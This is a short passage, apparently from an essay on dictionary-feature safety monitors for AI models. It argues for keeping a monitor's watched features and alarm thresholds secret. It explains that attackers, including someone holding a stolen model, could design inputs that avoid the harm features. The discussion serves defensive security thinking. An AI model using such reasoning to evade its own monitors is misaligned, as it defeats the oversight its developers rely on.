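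Developers have a stronger case for keeping a monitor's exact settings secret than for withholding a whole dictionary. An attacker who knew which features were watched, and what level of activity triggered an alarm, would know what to avoid, while most research on the model doesn't require these settings. Keeping them private gives some protection even if the model is stolen, because a thief who trained a new dictionary would probably get somewhat different features. But the new dictionary would describe the same activations, so inputs designed to avoid its harm features might also avoid the developer's.
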